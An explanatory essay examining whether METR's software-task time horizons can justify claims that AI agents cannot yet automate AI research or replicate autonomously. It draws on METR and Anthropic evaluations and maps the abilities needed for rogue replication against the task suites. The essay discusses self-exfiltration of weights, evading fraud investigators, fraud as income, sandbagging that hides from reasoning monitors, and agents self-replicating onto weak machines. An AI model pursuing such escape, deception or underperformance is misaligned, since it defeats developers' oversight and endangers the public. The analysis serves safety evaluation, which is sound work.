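# Whether software-task time horizons measure the capabilities behind AI autonomy threats

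## What is a time horizon, and which threats is it used to judge?

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own, with difficulty expressed as the time a person would need. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has since become one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress.

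In its 2025 reports on OpenAI's models, METR also took modest time horizons as evidence that the models could not yet act as independent threats, for instance by keeping themselves running against human wishes or by taking over the work of AI research. This conclusion does not obviously follow, because the tests are mostly self-contained, automatically marked programming problems, while the feared events involve guarded networks, money, opponents and long stretches of open-ended work.

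### How METR builds the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard engineering problems from machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of one to thirty seconds that METR wrote to place pre-2023 models on the same scale.

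The tasks vary widely in length. In a three-second task, the agent must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script to do the conversion. In an eight-hour task, it must rewrite a financial backtesting program to run on graphics chips, with the goal of making it thirty times as fast.

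David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explained the choice of software in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said the threats that worry METR most depend on skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, so the tasks bear on them directly. Software is also much easier to grade automatically than, say, fiction. He was less sure of another reason, that developers concentrate on these fields and methods that work there may later carry over to others. He conceded that this focus makes AI look more capable than it is in other fields.

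METR measured how long each task takes by timing paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow worker than an ordinary average is. Rein defends excluding failed attempts on the grounds that people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as lacking a particular tool, getting bored, or quitting early to move on to a task that pays better.

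When a task has no usable human timing, METR relies on expert estimates. This matters little for the suite as a whole but more for its longest tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026).

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR first tries out tools and prompts on a small practice set and fixes failures unrelated to skill, to get the model to show its full ability. This step is called elicitation. METR then launches several independent runs per task (eight in the original paper, six in later practice), each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program scores every run. If a score is a matter of degree, METR converts it to pass or fail at a threshold representing human performance. For RE-Bench,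 the threshold is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated and mark them as failures.

The suite has since changed again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest round of tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. The 2025 safety judgements are based on the earlier suites.

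### From pass rates to hours

Agents do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each agent's results, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the agent's probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the same curve equals 0.8.

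For example, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes) and an 80% horizon of around 30 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so β times (ln 162 − ln 30) must equal ln 4. The difference of the logarithms is 1.69 and ln 4 is 1.39, which gives a β of about 0.82. At that value, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

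These two parameters determine the whole curve. For a 20-hour task, t is 1,200 minutes and ln 162 − ln 1,200 is −2.00. Multiplying by 0.82 gives −1.64, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^1.64), or about 16%. The same calculation gives 69% for a one-hour task and 29% for an eight-hour task.

This calculation is only an illustration. It recovers the slope from two rounded figures, and few tasks in the suite take close to 20 hours, so the curve's shape at that length depends more on the formula than on observation. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even with the slope held fixed, that range puts the success rate at 20 hours anywhere from about 9% to 27%. METR also tested the model, partly in an earlier version, on two projects that it estimated at over 20 hours each, and all ten attempts failed. That result is consistent with a 16% success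 rate, but also with a much lower one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a more general definition. For a given agent and population of tasks, let p(t) be the agent's average probability of success on the tasks that take humans time t. Provided p falls steadily as t grows, the horizon at success rate q is the value of t at which p(t) equals q. This definition makes explicit, as the formula does not, that a time horizon depends on the population of tasks as well as the agent, so a different population can give the same agent a different horizon.

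METR does not use release dates in the fit. It adds them afterwards to draw its chart, where it found a steady exponential rise. Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, starting from two seconds for GPT-2. Using the enlarged task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

### What the number does not mean

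A time horizon measures task difficulty, though the most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page for its current figures, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are those where each step depends on earlier ones, such as fixing a complicated program when every repair exposes a new fault.

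A 50% success rate is also largely an average of tasks a model solves consistently and tasks it fails consistently. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models: in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This matters for safety because an agent that averages 16% on 20-hour tasks may be able to do about a sixth of them quite dependably, and the average doesn't show whether a dangerous task is among them.

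One of the paper's main authors wrote, in a note that METR published nine months after the paper, that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. According to the note, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, METR bases its task times on skilled workers who have never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A "two-hour" task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and it may take somebody who knows the code only a few minutes.

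People also read the figures as far more exact than they are. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Switching to the larger suite in January 2026 raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimate.

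Human timings also introduce error, which METR's published intervals leave out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. Counting failed human attempts as evidence of difficulty raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between workers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon. This is a problem for safety judgements, because a claim that a model falls short of some dangerous ability is about the model's level.

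Finally, a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can be trusted with all work that takes less than two hours. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and METR cannot measure horizons at such rates. The note's author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent check on reliability, and better results on very hard tasks can even lower it.

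### The threats

An autonomy threat model describes how an AI acting without human direction could cause serious harm, and what abilities it would need to do so. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concentrated on two threats, automated AI research and rogue replication, which it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. Its argument from time horizons is that a model without the abilities for either poses little risk of takeover. Self-exfiltration is a possible first step towards rogue replication, but it requires different enough abilities to be treated separately.

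Self-exfiltration is an AI copying its own weights out of its developer's control. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The AI would have to gain access to the weights, move a large amount of data to a machine elsewhere, and avoid being stopped. How hard this is depends on the developer's security as much as on the model. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has already taken them, this step is unnecessary.

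In rogue replication, the step after self-exfiltration, AI agents get, keep and defend the resources they need to run and multiply independently of humans. Those resources are chiefly computing power and the money to pay for it, which the agents might earn or obtain by fraud. RepliBench, a set of direct tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the threat into four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating the weights, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. The division is useful because an AI could be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, setting up a model on a rented server is ordinary technical work, but keeping it running there requires evading fraud investigators and police who adapt their methods as they try to shut the operation down.

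Automated AI research means AI doing so much of AI research and development that progress speeds up greatly. The danger comes from the speed of progress, even if the AI stays on its developer's machines and follows instructions. Rein said METR's concern is that a single organisation could get far ahead of everyone else and gain power, while its methods for testing and supervising its models stop working because each new system outgrows them before anyone notices. He also gave the main reason for doubt: research needs computing power and data as well as labour, and a large number of automated researchers might soon run short of both.

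Developers and evaluators disagree on how much acceleration counts. METR's 2025 threshold was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster than researchers without AI help, or that otherwise sets off a rapid runaway in capabilities. Anthropic adopted a different threshold in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as requiring that overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI's own research work plausibly be the cause. The two figures can't be compared directly, because METR's refers to the speed of researchers and Anthropic's to the speed of progress. If Rein's bottlenecks are real, a large gain in researcher speed may yield a much smaller gain in the speed of progress. METR has begun to study acceleration from inside a developer, in its *Independent Assessment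 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Does the test measure the ability?

Whether a time horizon can support judgements about such threats depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for psychological qualities such as intelligence or anxiety. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, and no single outcome settles whether a test measures them. They argued that researchers have to judge such a test by predicting how its scores will relate to other tests and to behaviour, and then checking those predictions.

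AI evaluation has the same difficulty. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark developers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. These weaknesses undercut the conclusions drawn from the benchmarks.

Nguyen and Fithian applied the idea to time horizons by asking five questions. Do the tasks represent real ones? Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability describe the results well enough? Does human time have an objective meaning that is the same across tasks? Does it predict which tasks an AI will fail? Do equal steps in human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty across the whole scale? They assumed favourable answers to the first three and tested the last two. Human time predicted failure well over the suite as a whole. But between about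 two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

That result bears on whether the horizon is a sound measure of software ability. The safety argument also requires that software ability be linked to the ability to escape, survive or do research. Nguyen and Fithian's statistics cannot establish that link, because they took the first of their own questions for granted. One way to examine it is to compare the content of the tasks with the demands of each threat. If nothing in the suite involves an opponent, for example, a score on it is weak evidence about a model's ability to evade one. Another way is to see whether tests built differently, above all direct tests of replication or research,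 rank models similarly and put them at a similar distance from danger. The strictest check is to compare predictions with what happened, which is now possible for METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the six months it made claims about have passed.

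## How do evaluators argue from a time horizon to the absence of a threat?

In an inability argument, evaluators claim that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm would require. METR made one in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it. It published its reasoning in enough detail for readers to check each step. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It also concluded that, if progress stayed on trend, the agents OpenAI developed over the next six months would be unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to replicate on their own. It therefore judged the risk of an AI takeover from those agents to be very low.

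METR included a forecast because a model can cause either harm before its developer releases it. An assessment of only the released model would miss a stronger one already running inside the company. METR's earlier report on GPT-5 made a claim about "incremental" development, defined as improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 model to GPT-5. METR later decided that defining the forecast by how much models improve was circular. The forecast in the November report covers a period of time instead, so later measurements can prove it wrong.

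### From one measurement to a six-month limit

The argument starts from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. An overestimate would only make the argument more cautious, so METR looked mainly for reasons why the figure might be too low. It let the model process up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, the highest limit it had used, and found little benefit beyond five million. It also tried different scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the horizon appeared to drop below one hour, less than half of METR's figure, although METR couldn't run it on exactly the same tasks. That was reassuring about METR's standard scaffold, but it also shows how much a score depends on the scaffold used.

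METR then checked whether the result was on trend. It fell between the predictions of two trend lines, one doubling every seven months and a more recent one doubling every four. The score was only 18% higher than GPT-5's after about three and a half months, a slower rise than either line predicts, but METR was checking the level of the score, not the size of the latest increase. A score far above the lines would have suggested that progress had sped up, making past progress a poor guide, while one far below them might have meant that METR hadn't brought out the model's full ability or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

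To estimate how far OpenAI's agents might advance, METR used a bootstrap, a method that gauges uncertainty by repeating an analysis on many random resamples of the data. Each resample gave an estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected the horizon forward at that rate, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

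The 60-day shift adds two months of growth to every projection. That raises the projected horizon by about 40% if horizons double every four months, and by about 22% if they double every seven.

A simpler calculation shows roughly how cautious the result is. April is about five months after the report, and the shift adds two more. Over those seven months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5.4 hours at the slower rate and about 9 hours at the faster one. METR's figure is higher because it also allows for the current horizon being longer than measured and growth being faster than estimated.

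METR expected most reasonable versions of this extrapolation to stay below 20 hours, and it adopted 20 hours as its working limit. The extra margin is smaller than it looks, because going from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours takes only a little over two months at a four-month doubling time, and the April figure already falls about a month short of the six months that METR's conclusions cover. That autumn, METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the tasks driving the measure mostly took people eight hours or less, so the limit also lies beyond most of the tasks.

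The percentile covers uncertainty about the model's horizon and the growth rate, but it assumes that growth continues much as before. It does not account for a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend, and it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little record of successful ones.

The starting level also matters. In its most generous recount, METR accepted runs that its reviewers had judged to be cheating and dropped seven tasks that seemed faulty. The horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours to 17.4 hours. METR said this still seemed far from concerning, which is fair for the model it tested. But the recount nearly doubles the starting level, and raising the April projection in proportion gives about 26 hours, well above the 20-hour limit. METR had good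 grounds for rejecting the cheating runs, so 26 hours is probably too high. Even so, the limit depends on scoring decisions as well as on the trend.

### From the limit to the threats

An agent with a 20-hour horizon would be very capable, but METR expected it to fail more than half the time at projects that METR estimated would take an expert programmer more than 20 hours. Examples included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the agent would still fail more than a fifth of the time at day-long tasks such as building an expert player for a new board game.

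These are predictions about test tasks. METR applied them to the real world by also assuming that agents rarely do as well in practice as they do on benchmarks. It based this assumption on experience with earlier agents. For example, AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no productivity gain in one trial. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on practical ability. Its argument depends heavily on this assumption, because uncertainty about how test tasks relate to real ones would normally widen an estimate in both directions, but METR counted it as an additional margin of safety.

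METR gave a specific reason to think that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for automated AI research. Reading, checking and correcting an agent's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to write it, at least in some areas. If so, even an agent that writes code instantly cannot make that person ten times faster. If review takes 15% of the original time, for example, the speed-up is at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times. A tenfold speed-up would require agents that could do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, and METR thought the projected failure rates made that unlikely. OpenAI likewise judged that the model fell short of the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework.

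The argument against a rogue replication threat is less specific. METR argued that an agent trying to evade police and fraud investigators would need to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably, than the agents it was projecting could. It did not name a horizon at which replication would become plausible or explain how to calculate one. The conclusion that 20 hours falls short is a judgement by people who know the tests and the agents well. To refute it, someone would have to find an agent with a shorter horizon that replicated, or came close to doing so in a realistic test.

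METR also acknowledged that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without either ability, for instance by sabotaging work at the company that built them. It left general sabotage out of the assessment because it had trouble deciding which kinds to cover and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

### What METR took on trust

Several steps rely on statements by OpenAI that METR did not verify. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions early in the two-week evaluation, and later published a summary of the answers and said it assumed they were true.

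OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly pressured the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it had given METR any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. It described the measured abilities as consistent with the growth in computing power used for training. It also said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

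An outside evaluator needs statements like these because low scores alone cannot show whether a model lacks an ability or is concealing it. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. METR searched 81 records of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. It did this partly by hand and partly with an automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR called the evidence weak. The search also depended on OpenAI's assurance about training, because a model trained to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning could have underperformed deliberately without the records showing it.

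The extrapolation also relies on information from OpenAI. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that METR said supported the 20-hour limit, but readers cannot check this.

Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing conclusions based on non-public information. METR said there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential material, and that it had changed no conclusions as a result. It still warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed gathering more evidence inside companies, by analysing a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its progress.

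### Anthropic's task-length checkpoint

Anthropic once used a similar inference in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set two thresholds for AI research ability. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The policy also set an easier checkpoint, the ability to perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would consider a model's failure to reach this checkpoint sufficient to rule out both thresholds.

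The checkpoint also served as an early warning of autonomous replication. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had treated early replication abilities as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this trigger with the checkpoint, which called only for more testing and preparation. It said it no longer thought replication abilities at the original level would require the stronger safeguards.

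In May 2025, Anthropic used two tests to see whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the checkpoint. The first was a set of 42 real software problems, each estimated to take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 16.6 of them on average, or 40%, which was below Anthropic's cut-off of 50%. The second was a single task, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The model succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%, which was above the cut-off of 20%. Anthropic declared the second test saturated, meaning that models now did too well on it for the results to rule anything out. It concluded that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher based on harder research tests and a survey of four staff members, none of whom thought the model could.

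One of those harder tests shows how a low score can mislead. On a suite of small research projects, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that was weaker on most research and engineering tests, scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected part of the gap arose because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. Both scores were far below the cut-off of 0.6, so this did not affect the conclusion, but with a cut-off of 0.4 Anthropic would have flagged only the weaker model.

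Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold for automated AI research by its results, without mentioning task length. One way to meet the threshold is the doubled rate of AI progress mentioned earlier. Another is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

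These results are closer to the danger than task lengths are, but they are harder to test in advance. By early 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, and the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

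METR also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. So an evaluator who sets the required ability too high can correctly show that a model lacks it and still miss the danger.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

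### Which errors break the argument?

The arguments from task length have the same form:

1. If a model had the dangerous ability, it would score high on the software tasks.
2. The model does not score high.
3. Therefore, the model does not have the dangerous ability.

This argument is a modus tollens, which is a valid form, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. A dangerous model with a low score would refute the premise that dangerous models score high. An agent with a very long horizon that is useless outside the test would not affect the argument, because the premise does not imply that high-scoring models are dangerous.

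This is why METR could count the gap between benchmarks and practice in its favour. It also means that the overall correlation between time horizons and real-world ability does not show whether the argument works. A weak correlation would defeat the argument if it arose because some low-scoring agents are more able than they seem, but not if it arose because many high-scoring agents do worse in practice than their scores suggest.

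In reality, nobody can be certain that every dangerous model would score high. Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance a low score gives when that is only probable:

P(dangerous | low) = P(low | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(low)

P(dangerous) is the prior, which is the probability, before anyone sees its score, that the model is dangerous. P(low) is the probability of a low score across dangerous and harmless models together.

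Suppose the prior is 5%, so that 50 of 1,000 imaginary models are dangerous and 950 are harmless. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Assumption | Harmless models scoring low | Dangerous models scoring low | Chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models seldom score low | 855 (90%) | 5 (10%) | 5/860 = 0.6% |
| Dangerous models often score low | 855 (90%) | 25 (50%) | 25/880 = 2.8% |
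| The test overstates every model's ability | 475 (50%) | 1 (2%) | 1/476 = 0.2% |

If only 10% of dangerous models score low, a low score cuts the probability of danger from 5% to 0.6%. If half of them do, the probability falls only to 2.8%, even though harmless models score the same as before. If the test overstates every model's ability, a low score is even more reassuring, but half of the harmless models then score high and the evaluator has to clear them some other way.

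The prior probability that a model is dangerous also matters, and it should rise as AI improves. With a prior of 30%, the same low score would leave a 4.5% chance of danger if 10% of dangerous models score low, and a 19% chance if half do. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a low score is as reassuring for next year's models as for this year's, even if the test works just as well.

METR could not count how often dangerous models score low, because in November 2025 it had no collection of known dangerous models to test. The estimate has to come from reasoning about how a dangerous model might score low. The model might hold back on the tasks, or the evaluator might use a scaffold that suits it badly. The threat might depend on something the tasks barely involve, such as deceiving people. A model might also be bad at most long tasks but good at the few that matter. And if thousands of copies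 can each try, one may succeed even if the success rate is low.

### The premises

METR's conclusion about OpenAI's agents rests on six premises, all of which evidence could count against:

1. METR's tests brought out nearly all of the model's ability. This would be false if a better scaffold or a larger budget raised the horizon several times over, or if investigators found that the model had deliberately underperformed.
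2. No model that OpenAI developed in the following six months would have a horizon above 20 hours. Later measurements can test this, provided they count a model from the date OpenAI first had it and not from its release.
3. Agents do no better at the real work involved in a threat than at software tasks that take people equally long. Researchers can check this by giving agents messier work and comparing the results.
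4. Automating AI research and rogue replication both require more ability than a 20-hour horizon represents. Evidence against this could come from an agent with a shorter horizon that passed realistic tests of replication, or that made researchers ten times faster.
5. A takeover would have to involve one of those two abilities. Serious sabotage by an agent that had neither would be a reason to doubt this.
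6. OpenAI's statements were accurate and complete. An auditor with access to its training records and unreleased models could find out.

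## Which parts of escape, replication and resource acquisition do software tasks test?

METR judged that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable of rogue replication, but it did not calculate what replication requires. Testing that judgement requires knowing what tasks replication involves and how closely they resemble those in METR's suites.

### What a self-sustaining AI would have to do

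METR studied this threat before it measured time horizons. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called it "autonomous replication and adaptation" and divided it into four abilities. The AI would have to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy was failing and try another. In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treats agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR's 2025 reports use this later version, in which an AI must also defend what it has acquired.

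Kinniment and colleagues left escape off the 2023 list because they wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights. They also pointed out that a thief could train the model further to make it better at surviving. The stolen version might then be more capable than the one the developer tested, and a time horizon measured before the theft would be out of date.

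For that study METR chose 12 tasks that it thought were easier than replication. It was fairly confident that any AI able to replicate under messy real conditions could do most or all of them, so failing them would be evidence that an AI could not replicate. The time-horizon argument has the same logic, but its tasks come from software work in general, while the 2023 tasks were based on the threat. Because people supervised and graded the 2023 runs, METR could include tasks that involved online accounts, payments and dealing with a person, whose replies the researchers simulated. Agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest tasks. They often failed to open accounts with online services, which has little to do with programming. METR judged these agents far from able to replicate, but it would not extend that judgement to the next generation of models.

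The requirement to make money can be put more exactly. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition under which an agent pays its own way:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. Its costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and making failed attempts. Failed attempts only add to its costs, so an unreliable agent can still break even. Suppose each attempt at a paid job costs c, succeeds with probability p, and earns v if it succeeds. The agent breaks even when pv is at least c. If p is 16%, the illustrative success rate given earlier for 20-hour tasks, a success has to earn at least 6.25 times what an attempt costs. Whether an agent can break even therefore depends on the price of the work and of computing as much as on the agent's skill.

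In an online debate among AI safety researchers in 2024, one participant argued that a rogue agent would earn no surplus from paid work, because ordinary companies would set AI agents to the same work and their competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing. The argument is good for honest work but weaker for fraud, where income doesn't depend on offering the lowest price.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent tied to one machine or account stops when somebody shuts that down, however much money the agent has. The ability to copy itself doesn't ensure that a model can survive, either. In tests reported in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), some models that copied themselves in most runs never responded usefully when their deployment faced termination.

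Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use replication as a threshold for safeguards. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's 2024 policy reduced replication to a checkpoint, and that its 2026 policy leaves it out of the thresholds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. Ruling out the threat therefore depends more on general measures of autonomy, such as the time horizon.

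### What the suites contain

The table compares the abilities involved in these threats with the task suites METR used for its 2025 judgements. The ratings are rough because METR keeps most of its tasks private to stop developers from training on them.

| Ability | What the suites contain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up software and AI models on new machines | Configuring software packages; machine-learning engineering | Good |
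| Finding and repairing technical faults | Many tasks, up to subtle faults in large software libraries | Good |
| Improving an AI model or its tools | A few eight-hour research tasks, mostly on small or old models | Fair |
| Getting past computer security | Cybersecurity challenges, in surroundings that seldom change by themselves | Partial |
| Changing strategy after a failure | Part of many longer tasks, though mistakes rarely cost much | Partial |
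| Managing scarce money and computing power | Few tasks | Weak |
| Withstanding an opponent | Five tasks that require code robust to an adversary | Weak |
| Earning money from customers or victims | Nothing | None |
| Hiring, persuading or deceiving people | Nothing | None |
| Hiding from investigators | Nothing | None |
| Keeping an operation going for months | Nothing; the longest task in the original suite takes a person 30 hours | None |

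The rows are empty largely because of how METR builds its tasks. A program has to be able to score each result, which favours closed problems with a definite answer, and no program can easily judge whether an agent would have persuaded a stranger to do something. Kwa and colleagues list other differences from real work. No task involves another autonomous agent, as a partner or a competitor. Very few tasks can be ruined by a single mistake, partly because METR also pays people to attempt the tasks, and this would be more expensive if one mistake could ruin an attempt. They compare real work to chess, in which one blunder can lose a winning position.

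The suites are more informative about changing strategy than the table may suggest, because the researchers also read records of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only 2 of 32, even though its failures came on harder tasks. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of the 32, twice as many as the older model. Recovering from an error message is also easier than recovering from an investigation, because the error message doesn't change while the agent thinks.

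METR's argument can hold despite these gaps, because an inability argument needs only one ability that the threat requires, that the suite measures well, and that the model lacks. If a model has to keep a server running itself to replicate, and can't, then METR had no need to test how persuasive it is. The gaps matter if the threat requires only modest technical skill, or if an untested ability can make up for a lack of it. For example, an agent that can get a competent person to run its servers doesn't need to be able to run them itself.

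### Why long-task skill might be necessary

Almost every part of the threat includes technical work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that sets up a copy of itself incorrectly has to find the fault before the copy can do anything else. METR intends its long tasks to have this structure, and it's reasonable to expect that an agent that loses track of what it's doing in a ten-hour debugging problem would do the same in this work.

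Small daily risks of failure also compound over a long operation. An operation with a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake each day has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 days (0.99 to the power of 100). With a daily chance of 99.9%, that rises to 90%. If replication requires this kind of reliability over months, an agent that fails half its 20-hour tasks seems far from reliable enough.

The tasks let an agent fail and try again, so it will score better than it would if its first failure raised an alarm. Its time horizon then overstates its ability to survive opposition, an error that makes METR's conclusion safer.

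Escape from a well-guarded developer fits this reasoning best. The AI has only one target and cannot choose an easier one, and the developer can watch for attempts and fix a weakness after each. But no measurement of the model can show how good the developer's security is.

### Weak targets, repeated attempts and human help

An AI has more choice of targets outside the developer's premises. METR gives an agent a fixed list of tasks and averages the results, but an agent looking for money or computing power can skip hard targets, so its prospects depend on the weakest ones it can find. Air and colleagues set up machines with a single easy weakness and no other defences, then had agents copy models onto them. This test doesn't show that an agent could defeat a competent defender, but a replicating agent may not need to if it can find poorly defended machines.

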